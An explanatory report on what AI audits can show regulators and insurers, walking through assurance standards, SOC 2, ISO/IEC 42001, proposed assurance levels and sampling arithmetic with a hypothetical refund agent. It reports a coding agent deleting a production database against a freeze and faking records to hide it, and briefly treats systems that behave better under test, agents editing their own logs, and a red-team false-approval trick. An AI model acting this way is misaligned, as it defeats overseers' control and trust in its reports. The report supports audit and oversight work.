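# What AI Audits Can Establish for Regulators and Insurers, and the Limits of That Assurance

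## What an AI audit is and why regulators and insurers want one

In an AI audit, an independent party compares an AI system, or the organisation behind it, with written requirements and reports the result to others. The organisation may be a developer, which builds a model, or a deployer, which puts a system based on that model to use. Regulators read audit reports to learn whether a company obeys the rules. Insurers read them to judge how much a company's AI is likely to cost them. Regulators and insurers can see little of what happens inside these companies, so they depend on auditors who have more access.

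Much of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from accounting. The International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 is accountants' general standard for examining things other than past financial statements. Malaysian accountants follow the text in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). "Assurance" here means the justified confidence an audit gives readers in a stated claim. Under the standard, an auditor must gather enough good evidence to reach a conclusion that raises the confidence of someone other than the party being examined.

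### The parts of an audit

In a hypothetical example, a retailer uses an outside developer's model to run an AI agent, a system that takes actions with little human supervision. The agent answers customers and issues refunds of up to $500, but an employee must approve any refund above $100 before it is paid. The retailer's insurer wants to know whether that approval step works, so the retailer hires an audit firm to find out.

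| Part | What it is | In the refund example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audited party | The organisation responsible for whatever the auditor examines | The retailer |
| Auditor | The independent party that gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion | The audit firm |
| Reader | Whoever relies on the report | The insurer, and perhaps later a consumer regulator |
| Subject | The system, control or record under examination | The approval step, from January to June |
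| Criteria | The written requirements against which the auditor judges | The retailer's policy: no refund above 100 dollars without a named employee's approval, and none above 500 dollars at all |
| Evidence | The information behind the auditor's conclusion | Payment records matched with approval records, staff interviews, trial refunds |
| Opinion | The auditor's written conclusion | The approval step worked as the policy requires throughout the period |

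For a review to count as assurance, ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, requires at least one intended reader besides the party responsible for the subject. That reader can be in the same organisation, as when a board wants an independent view of its own managers. A review that the retailer's managers commission purely for themselves is advice rather than assurance.

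The criteria cause more trouble. ICAEW asks that they be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The retailer's policy meets most of these requirements but is arguably incomplete, because nothing in it stops the agent from paying the same customer five refunds of 90 dollars in an afternoon. The retailer would lose 450 dollars without any employee having reviewed the refunds, and an auditor could still truthfully report that the retailer had followed its policy. The problem is worse for vaguer qualities such as fairness or explainability, because without agreed criteria each reader can take a conclusion about them to mean something different. A joint report by the American and Canadian accountants' institutes, summarised in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, named the lack of suitable criteria as one of the main obstacles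 to auditing AI.

ISAE 3000 treats the quantity of evidence separately from its quality. Twenty payments that the auditor traced through the bank are stronger evidence than ten thousand log entries that the retailer's own staff exported and could have edited. An AI agent under audit may itself have tampered with the record. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for AI insurance whose lead author works for an AI underwriting company, lists one such case. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite orders to freeze all changes, and faked about 4,000 records to cover the deletion.

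Auditors can give their opinion with more or less confidence, and the profession distinguishes "reasonable" from "limited" assurance accordingly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of a downstream company, such as the retailer, is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model or system the company builds on. (Brundage directs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits.) This looks too strong for the approval step. If ordinary payment software blocks every refund above 100 dollars until an employee clicks "approve", the auditor can test that software without trusting the model. The requirement is reasonable for a claim that the agent tells customers the truth about the refund policy, because the answer comes from the model. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund policy that its customer-service chatbot had invented,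 a case that Trout and colleagues also list.

### Evaluations, red-teaming, certificates, inspections and safety cases

According to Accounting Today's summary, the accountants' institutes found that people use "AI audit" for many kinds of work, some of it done by consultancies that may not follow the professional standards that bind accountants. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the United Kingdom, few if any of them certified by the national accreditation body. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that "assurance over AI" is a better term, because "AI audit" could also mean a financial audit in which the auditor uses AI.

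A model evaluation is a test of what a model or system does. Suppose a tester gives the refund agent 1,000 old complaints and finds that it grants the wrong amount in 30 of them, an error rate of 3 percent. An auditor might then compare that rate with a requirement and tell an outsider whether the retailer meets it. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it, and reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. In their scheme, an audit can involve both.

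Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers try to provoke behaviour that the system's owner does not want. For example, a tester might pose as a customer and tell a retailer's AI agent that a supervisor has already approved a 400-dollar refund, to see whether the agent pays it. If the agent pays, the retailer has found a flaw to fix, but a refusal shows only that this attack failed.

Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a system or organisation meets a standard. The classic example is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address fire hazards from electrical equipment. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers came to use its mark to decide whether to cover a product, and lawmakers later wrote the mark into law. A certificate is often based on an audit, but it reduces the auditor's findings to a pass. An insurer who sees a certificate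 on the retailer's website can't tell from it that the approval step was down for three weeks in March.

In a government inspection, officials use legal powers to check compliance with the law. After a run of complaints, a consumer-protection agency might order a retailer to hand over its refund records and fine it for any violations it finds in them. An auditor normally works under a contract and cannot fine anyone.

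Governments can carry out inspections themselves, but Brundage and colleagues argue that they have two reasons to want private auditors. Most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to keep pace with the technology, and private auditing keeps oversight from concentrating in a single institution. Governments would still set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent work. The argument about expertise is plausible but not decisive. Brundage and colleagues themselves report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Some governments can evidently do some of this work, but it is much less clear whether they could do it continuously for every developer.

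A safety case is a developer's own structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them, and a deployer can write one too. The retailer might argue that the payment software rejects any refund above 500 dollars, an employee checks everything above 100 dollars, and the agent handles about 200 refunds a day, so the business can bear the worst plausible daily loss. An auditor can then test each step, but until that happens the safety case is only the retailer's own argument. Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models), has already done something close to this. It wrote a report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits of frontier AI, at the lowest of their four proposed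 levels of rigour.

### The information problem

The retailer can read its logs, question its staff and count near-misses, while an outsider can try the chatbot and read what the retailer publishes. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies have the access to assess their own systems but lack credibility because they have a stake in the answer, and outside assessors who may be credible usually lack the access. When a developer publishes test results, readers can rarely tell exactly how it ran the tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

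Publishing more would help only up to a point. Some details would be useful to attackers, others are legitimate trade secrets, and many need an expert to interpret them. An auditor can review confidential material and publish only the conclusions.

The company knows its controls and its history, but not all of its risks. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have trouble anticipating the external risks of their own systems, and the retailer may not know how its agent would respond to a kind of fraud that nobody has tried yet. An auditor can pass on what the company knows and may catch something it has missed. But if nobody understands how the agent would behave in some situation, an audit does not supply that knowledge.

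Regulators receive compliance claims that they have no means of verifying. A retailer can file the sentence "An employee approves all refunds above 100 dollars" whether its staff check each of those refunds or approve them all unread. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams at AI developers to narrow their work or sign off early so that a product can ship on time, and managers under such pressure may well believe a misleading claim that they file. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees regulators moving from asking companies to document how they manage AI risk to asking them to show that the processes work.

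An insurer faces two problems. The first is adverse selection, which occurs when an insurer that cannot tell good risks from bad charges them the same price, so the good ones leave and the bad ones stay. Suppose two retailers use AI agents that handle refunds and look identical from outside. The careful retailer expects to lose 10,000 dollars a year and the careless one 50,000. An insurer that cannot distinguish them charges each the average, 30,000 dollars, leaving aside its own costs and profit. That is three times the careful retailer's expected loss, so it cancels. The insurer now collects 30,000 dollars from the careless retailer and expects to pay out 50,000. Raising the price to 50,000 would give the careful retailer even less reason to come back.

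*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to price insurance for AI agents, reports the same pattern. Under a flat price, customers who used agents for lower-risk work such as document processing subsidised customers who used them for financial operations by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode. The lower-risk customers then left the insurance pool.

Careful and careless AI companies differ a lot in practice. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were similar in ability and age, but the results varied widely, apparently because the companies had built different safeguards. An insurer that looked only at what kind of model each company sold would have missed most of the difference.

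It is harder to establish whether insurers are currently misjudging their customers. Trout and colleagues point to two surveys. In one, nearly half of respondents from the Lloyd's insurance market, almost all of them underwriters, thought that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The gap suggests that underwriters may be too optimistic, but the surveys asked different people about different things, and "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature". Trout and colleagues concede that some underwriters may also have picked better customers, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

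Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk once insured against the losses. The retailer pays employees to approve refunds above 100 dollars. After buying cover, it might raise that threshold to 300 dollars, saving wages and leaving the extra losses to the insurer. An audit before the policy begins can help the insurer tell the two retailers apart, but it cannot reveal a change the retailer makes three months later. To guard against such changes, the insurer needs further checks during the policy or a deductible, which is the share of each loss that the policyholder bears.

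Demand for AI audits rose in 2026 partly because governments began to ask for them. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Six AI companies also agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Ordinary businesses also had a reason to show that they control their AI, because standard forms excluding generative AI from general liability insurance became available in January, according to Recamara's *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (2026).

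### From a clean report to a responsible company

If the audit firm gives the retailer a clean report, the insurer would like to conclude that the retailer manages its agent responsibly and is a better risk than its competitors. A regulator would like to conclude something similar and turn its attention elsewhere. That conclusion depends on five premises.

1. **The report makes a definite claim.** "An employee approved every refund above 100 dollars from January to June" is definite. "The retailer governs its AI well" leaves the insurer nothing to check.
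2. **The evidence supports the claim.** Forty refunds from one quiet week in February are thin support for a claim about six months.
3. **The auditor could have found contrary facts, and would have reported them.** An auditor who sees only the records that the retailer picked out may never meet the bad ones, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract may play them down. The system may also behave better under test than in use. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran clean only when their software detected an emissions test.
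4. **The claim still holds for the system now in use.** The retailer may have switched to a new model in July. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.
5. **Meeting the criteria indicates responsible management and lower expected harm.** The five refunds of 90 dollars are a counterexample in miniature: the retailer kept to its policy and lost the money anyway.

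The conclusion depends on all five premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If an insurer gave each premise a 90 percent chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all five hold would be only 59 percent (0.9 to the fifth power). In practice, the doubts are related. If a retailer is willing to doctor its records, the evidence is less reliable, the auditor is less likely to catch the problem, and the retailer is less likely to be a responsible company. If a premise fails, the retailer may still be well run, but the insurer can't learn that from the audit.

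## What an audit report asserts, and with how much confidence

The retailer's audit firm concluded that the approval step worked as the policy required from January to June. Although this conclusion seems definite enough to satisfy the first premise, the insurer can make little use of it without knowing which refunds the firm examined, how many missed approvals it would have accepted, and how thoroughly it checked them.

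### Scope, criteria and materiality

The scope of an audit is whatever the auditor agreed to examine. Suppose the retailer's agent handles refunds through a website chat and over the phone, and each uses different payment software. If the scope covers only the chat, the insurer learns nothing about the phone line from a clean report.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from an examination of one part. A frontier developer runs many models, including internal research models and versions built for single customers, so an auditor who examines the best-known product may miss a riskier one. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may do harm when other software chains its actions together. A developer may also protect its public service well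 but its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested. In all of these cases, the audit can be accurate and a reader would still be wrong to treat it as a verdict on the company.

The company has a lot of influence over the scope. Under ISAE 3000, the company compares itself with the criteria in an attestation engagement and the auditor checks the result, while in a direct engagement the auditor makes the comparison. Readers have some protection against selective statements, because ISAE 3000 treats an omission as a misstatement whether or not anyone intended it. If the retailer declares that employees approve all refunds above 100 dollars and leaves out the phone line, the auditor should object. But the auditor can sign if the retailer limits the statement to "refunds requested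 by chat", because the phone line is then outside its scope.

The company has similar latitude in choosing the criteria. A policy that requires approval only above 400 dollars is easier for a retailer to comply with than one that starts at 100 dollars, but the two audit opinions will read alike.

An auditor treats an error as a reason to change the conclusion only if it is material, which by convention means that it could reasonably be expected to change what readers decide. Suppose the agent paid 6,000 refunds above 100 dollars in the six months and 30 of them lacked approval. At about 150 dollars each, those 30 total about 4,500 dollars, and the insurer would probably charge the same premium. But suppose all 30 went through because the agent could mark its own requests as approved. A fraudster who discovered this could exploit it thousands of times, so the insurer would want to know even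 if it had happened only once. Past losses are a reasonable guide to materiality in accounts, but a much worse one for a safety control.

Different readers care about different errors. A consumer regulator may not mind overpaid refunds, but would mind if the agent wrongly turned away 30 customers. When a report serves readers with different concerns, the auditor has to consider both kinds of error or say which one the audit left out.

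### The forms of opinion

A "clean" report is one with an unqualified opinion. Auditors have three others.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | In the refund example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unqualified | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material error | The firm found a genuine approval for every refund it sampled |
| Qualified | There is a material error, or a gap in the evidence, but it is confined to one part | The step worked except for three weeks in March, when it was down |
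| Adverse | Material errors affect the claim as a whole | Staff approved refunds in bulk, unread, for all six months |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the claim as a whole | The retailer had deleted most of the approval records |

Under ISAE 3000, if an auditor cannot obtain the planned assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the auditor must either disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw from the engagement. An insurer that reads a disclaimer would learn that the auditor could not reach a conclusion, but it may learn nothing from a withdrawal, because the audited company can tell it that the audit is taking longer than expected.

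Published audit reports will be favourable more often than auditors' initial findings. Brundage and colleagues mostly give examples of favourable conclusions, and explain that in practice the developer works with the auditor and can fix problems before publication. Fixing them improves safety, but it also makes the published opinion weaker evidence of how the company behaves when no auditor is there.

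### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor can give an unqualified opinion on a claim that is materially misstated. Accountants call the risk of such an inappropriate conclusion "engagement risk". ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance, which differ in how much engagement risk the auditor accepts.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion outright. The auditor might write, "In our opinion, the approval step operated in line with the refund policy, in all material respects, from 1 January to 30 June."

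For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, and reports only whether they found a problem. The auditor might write, "On the basis of our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to think the approval step departed materially from the policy." The value of this statement depends on where the auditor looked. According to Ciferi's *ISAE 3000 assurance engagements guide*, the work consists mainly of asking questions and analysing figures for unusual patterns. An auditor who interviewed two managers and checked a chart of monthly refunds might miss the three-week outage.

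ISAE 3000 requires that limited-assurance work be likely to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". That minimum is low and far below reasonable assurance, so two limited-assurance reports with the same wording can have very different amounts of work behind them. The standard attaches no percentage to either level, so an insurer that wants one has to read the auditor's summary of the work and make its own estimate.

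The document's title is not a reliable guide either. "Assurance" is a regulated term in many places, and Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware said in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that the company calls its product an "evaluation report" for that reason. Accountants also carry out "agreed-upon procedures", in which they run tests the client has listed and report the results without drawing a conclusion. ISAE 3000 excludes these from assurance. A retailer could send its insurer such a report on an accounting firm's letterhead, and the insurer might well mistake it for an audit.

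### The audit risk model

Financial auditors have a standard way to decide how much testing they need. In the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, a standard from the board that oversees audits of American public companies, the risk of a wrong opinion depends on three other risks. They carry over to the retailer's claim that employees approved every refund above 100 dollars:

- **Inherent risk** is the chance that the claim would be materially wrong if the retailer did nothing to check it.
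- **Control risk** is the chance that the retailer's own checks, such as a manager's weekly review, would fail to prevent or catch the error.
- **Detection risk** is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it too.

Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. The auditor can lower detection risk by testing more, or testing better. The PCAOB calls audit risk "a function of" these risks without giving a formula, but textbook treatments such as AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* multiply them:

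audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the firm thinks there is an 80 percent chance that busy staff would skip enough approvals to matter if nobody checked, and a 50 percent chance that the weekly review would miss this. If the firm wants an audit risk of at most 5 percent, detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so it must choose tests that would miss a material error no more than one time in eight.

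The insurer needs to know what share of clean reports are wrong, which is higher than the 5 percent. In 100 audits like this one, the claim would be false in 40 before testing. The tests would expose 35 of those and miss five. If the auditor never rejected a true claim, 65 reports would be clean, and five of them, or 7.7 percent, would be wrong.

The result also depends on the accuracy of the two estimates used to calculate it. If the weekly review actually misses 90 percent of such errors, the same tests leave an audit risk of 9 percent (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.125), and a reader could not tell this from the report.

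These estimates are especially hard to make for AI. A financial auditor judges inherent risk from long experience with similar accounts, but a refund agent may be only a few months old and may fail on an odd phrase that no human clerk would misunderstand. Control risk is hard to estimate because companies often use one model to check another. A checking model that catches 90 percent of errors in general may catch almost none of the first model's errors if both learned from similar data and have the same blind spots. Detection risk depends on whether the auditor knows how to test a model, and many accountants will need outside specialists for that. The IAASB (2026), the international board behind ISAE 3000, has amended its rules on using external experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

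In AI audits, the audit risk model is probably more useful as a record of the auditor's assumptions than as a calculation. An insurer that sees control risk set at 50 percent can at least ask where the number came from.

### How much a clean sample shows

One part of the problem has a fairly exact answer. Suppose the firm draws *n* of the 6,000 refunds at random and finds that an employee approved every one. How many of the rest could still lack approval?

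If a fraction *p* of all the refunds lack approval, one randomly drawn refund has a chance of 1 − *p* of being fine. The chance that all *n* are fine is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean sample would be a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This value of *p* is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a sample of that size would have less than a one in twenty chance of showing no failures.

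| Checks with no failures | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Refunds out of 6,000 that could lack approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 11.3% | 678 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 292 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 |

(For the last row, the firm would have checked half of all the refunds, so the true bound is somewhat tighter than the formula gives.)

The same arithmetic gives the sample size needed for a chosen detection risk. If the firm regards a 5 percent rate of missed approvals as material, 41 draws with no missed approvals bring the chance of overlooking that rate below 12.5 percent, and 59 bring it below 5 percent.

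The bound holds only under fairly strict assumptions. The auditor must draw at random from everything the claim covers, which rules out a sample of 60 refunds all taken from one week in February. The draws must be independent. A red-teamer who sends the agent 1,000 rewordings of the same trick may learn little more than by sending it once. The auditor must also report every check and can't throw away a bad sample and draw another.

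Each check must also detect failures. If the firm looks only for an approval record, it will pass refunds that an employee approved without reading. A check that catches only half the failures roughly doubles the bound, to 6/*n*, so 60 clean refunds would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 percent.

The most troublesome assumption for AI safety is that the cases in the sample resemble the ones that matter. An attacker doesn't pick messages at random. Suppose one message in 10,000 tricks the agent into paying without approval. An auditor who tries 3,000 random messages has a 74 percent chance of seeing no failure, while a fraudster whose script sends 50,000 has a better than 99 percent chance of finding one. If a harm would be serious at a rate of one in a million, an auditor needs about three million checks without a failure to establish a bound that low. An auditor can run that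 many automated tests on some systems, but can't have an expert read each answer.

### SOC 2: a date, a period and a choice of controls

An AI company's customers and insurers are likely to receive a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. Certified public accountants write these reports about companies that handle other companies' data, such as cloud providers. They use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

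Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* explains that the auditor concludes in a Type I report that the controls are suitably designed, and in a Type II report that they also operated effectively. A Type I report applies to a single date and a Type II report to a period, often six or twelve months. A Type I report on the retailer as of 30 June could therefore be accurate and still omit the March outage. In a Type II report for January to June, the auditor would list the controls, the tests and any exceptions, so the outage should appear if a test caught it. An auditor can note a few exceptions and still give an unqualified opinion, so a reader who stops at the first page may miss them.

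Suppose two companies that sell AI customer-service agents both have unqualified Type II reports for the same six months. At the first company, the auditor tested staff log-ins, backups and the approval of code changes. At the second, the auditor tested those controls as well as the filters for manipulated prompts and a weekly human review of the agent's answers. An insurer that saw only the two opinions would have no reason to prefer the second company.

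According to the *SOC 2 FAQs* of Baker Tilly, an American accounting firm, a SOC 2 report may cover any combination of the five categories as long as security is one of them. Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which are matters a company might address to meet it. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company's controls need not address every point, as long as they materially meet the criterion.

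The criteria now in force also contain nothing specific to AI, so auditors must decide how AI risks fit in. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* fits them into a general framework for internal control, starting with a company's ethics and governance and its assessment of risks. Another firm could reasonably do it differently. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a 2026 training session, covered when AI is relevant to a SOC examination.

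A SOC 2 report lists every control and test, so an insurer could learn what the audit covered by reading all of it. Each of the two reports makes a definite claim, so the first premise holds for a reader who studies one report closely. It fails for an underwriter who handles hundreds of applications and checks only whether each company has a "clean SOC 2 report". Even a careful reader can notice missing controls only by knowing which ones an AI company ought to have. Reports produced with little effort make the problem worse, and the Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes technology vendors that have entered the business promising "fast and easy" SOC reports.

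The AICPA has started to close the gap with draft SOC 2 criteria, published in October 2026, that add points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (an attacker's tampering with the data a model learns from) and training data management (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them early. In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for how a company describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

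This should help, but the AI topics that Umesh lists would be added as points of focus. If those remain optional, the two companies could still have different controls tested in 2028 and both get clean reports. A certification for AI systems and agents, which the AICPA is piloting with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, may offer a more specific alternative. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it should launch fully in early 2027.

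### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify against it

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work. To be certified, a company must show that it has an AI policy, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, assigns people to manage them, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. The company decides which of its activities the management system covers and which of the standard's listed controls apply, but it must justify leaving any control out.

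The certificate covers the management system, not the safety of any product. Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from a company that sells AI governance services, describes certification as evidence of a system "capable of governing AI risk". Even this seller's description leaves open whether the system governs the risk well. The retailer could assess the risk of raising its approval threshold from 100 to 300 dollars, record its reasons, name a manager responsible and go ahead. It would then lose more money than before, despite having followed its management system. Still, a retailer that has to review incidents and assign someone to fix them seems more likely to notice a three-week outage than one that doesn't.

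ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, applies to the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A certifier must use auditors who are competent in both AI and auditing, and must allow enough time for an audit given the organisation's size and its use of AI. An accreditation body can then examine the certifier. Accounting firms are among those that have sought accreditation, and one American firm, Aprio, gained it in July 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). Better certifiers make it more likely that a certified company has the management system it describes, but the certificate is still about that management system.

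### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees, how long the audit lasts and how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word.

| Level | Work and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests one system from outside, with a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
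| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inside of key systems, internal records, interviews across departments | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion among several parties; tampering with the monitoring tools or the hardware supply |
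| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware that can prove what ran on it | The company has kept to agreed restrictions even if it was trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields, because the auditor relies so heavily on the company's statements. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of that year, if companies and auditors standardised their methods and found ways to protect trade secrets.

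Brundage and colleagues called the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but labelled both dates uncertain. To rule out a secret training run at AAL-3, an auditor has to account for how all the company's chips have been used, and reliable methods for this hardly exist. The auditor also needs tools that detect when a model has changed, continuous access to internal messages about safety, and payment from someone other than the company. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company is cheating and has ample resources to do it. This level requires logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and inspectors to destroy some of the chips to check for tampering.

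At the two levels that Brundage and colleagues considered achievable, the auditor assumes that the developer isn't deceiving anyone. An AAL-2 audit can expose careless work and cherry-picked test results, which may well account for most problems. But a regulator who suspects a developer of hiding something can't resolve that suspicion with an audit that assumes good faith.

The scale also combines how much the auditor examined with how sure the auditor is, which ISAE 3000 keeps separate. An auditor could become almost certain within a week that a piece of payment software blocks unapproved refunds. The AALs have no obvious place for such strong evidence for a narrow claim, because higher levels mean more confidence about the company as a whole. A reader who sees "AAL-2" therefore still has to check what the auditor examined.

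Audits at these levels are too expensive for most businesses that use AI but don't develop it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. Even the careless retailer's expected loss from its refund agent was only $50,000 a year.

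## Audits of safety controls

The retailer's approval step is a safety control, meaning a technical or organisational measure intended to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. Companies that run AI agents usually combine several kinds of control.

| Kind of control | In the refund example | How it can fail while still in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on what the agent may do | Payment software rejects any refund above 500 dollars | The limit applies to cash refunds but not to gift cards |
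| Input and output filters | One filter blocks messages that look like attempts to manipulate the agent; another stops replies that contain other customers' data | An attacker writes in a language that the filter handles badly |
| Human approval | An employee approves each refund above 100 dollars | The employee clicks without reading |
| Logging | Software records each request, action and payment | The agent's own account can edit the log |
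| Incident response | A written plan names the manager who investigates faulty refunds | That manager left the company in February |
| Ability to halt the system | The duty manager can switch the agent off | The switch closes the chat, but payments already in the queue still go out |
| Information security | Only three engineers can change the agent's instructions | A former contractor's login still works |
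| Review before release | A committee tests each new version before customers meet it | The outside developer updates the model and the committee never hears of it |

Safety controls depend on one another. An approval step does little good if an unauthorized person can log in as the approver, and a log can prevent harm only if someone reads it in time to use the off switch. An insurer that asks for an audit of the approval step alone should expect the auditor to examine logins and logs as well.

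### Four questions about one control

The statement "An employee approves large refunds" can answer several different questions, and readers of audit reports easily misjudge which one it answers.

The easiest thing for an auditor to establish about a safety control is whether it exists. If a retailer's policy requires approval for payments, for example, the auditor opens the payment software and looks for the approval screen. Reading the policy is not enough, because the retailer may never have built the screen.

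The auditor next checks whether the control is well designed, meaning that it would achieve its purpose if everyone used it as intended. An approval step that lets the agent mark its own requests as approved fails this test.

Whether the control operated throughout the period is a separate question. To answer it, the auditor needs evidence covering January to June, including the three-week outage in March. SOC 2 has Type I reports for design and Type II reports for operation, and auditors divide the work for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a similar way. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a stage 1 audit of documents and design and a stage 2 audit of how the management system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

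The hardest question is whether the control reduces the risk enough. Suppose the retailer's approval step made sense on paper, and an employee reviewed every refund request above 100 dollars for six months. Fraudsters submitted 200 false claims averaging 300 dollars, and the employee caught 60 percent of them. The retailer paid the other 80 and lost 24,000 dollars. That is 48,000 a year, close to the 50,000 that the insurer expected the careless retailer to lose.

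An auditor can judge whether a control is sufficient only if somebody has said how much harm is acceptable. If the retailer's board had decided to accept at most 20,000 dollars a year in wrongly paid refunds, the auditor could compare the losses with that figure and report that the control falls short. Most policies contain no such figure, so auditors tend to report only whether the control operates, and readers decide for themselves whether it is sufficient.

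### The procedure, applied to the refund agent

The auditor starts with an inventory of every AI system in scope. The retailer lists one agent. A careful auditor compares that list with records the retailer keeps for other purposes, such as its bills from model developers and the list of accounts that can move money. The auditor might then find a second agent, which the marketing department set up to hand out vouchers.

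The auditor then uses a risk assessment to allocate time. The voucher agent can give away at most 10 dollars per customer, so the auditor may look at it briefly and spend most of the time on refunds. This allocation is a judgement that an insurer can reasonably ask to see.

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows a single case from start to finish and notes each step and who is responsible for it. Suppose the auditor follows a refund of 180 dollars and learns that any request left unanswered for 24 hours goes through automatically, because a programmer did not want customers to wait. The policy doesn't mention this. One case is enough to expose such a design fault, but it doesn't show how often requests went through this way.

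The auditor next inspects the approval log, the software change history, incident tickets and the staff rota. Records that different people keep for different reasons are useful because they can contradict each other. If the rota has nobody on approval duty on two Sundays in April but the log shows 60 approvals on those days, either someone worked off the rota or an automated process approved the refunds. The records also cover the period before staff knew about the audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. That is good for safety, but it means that records from before the retailer announced the audit are better evidence of usual practice than what the auditor observes on a visit.

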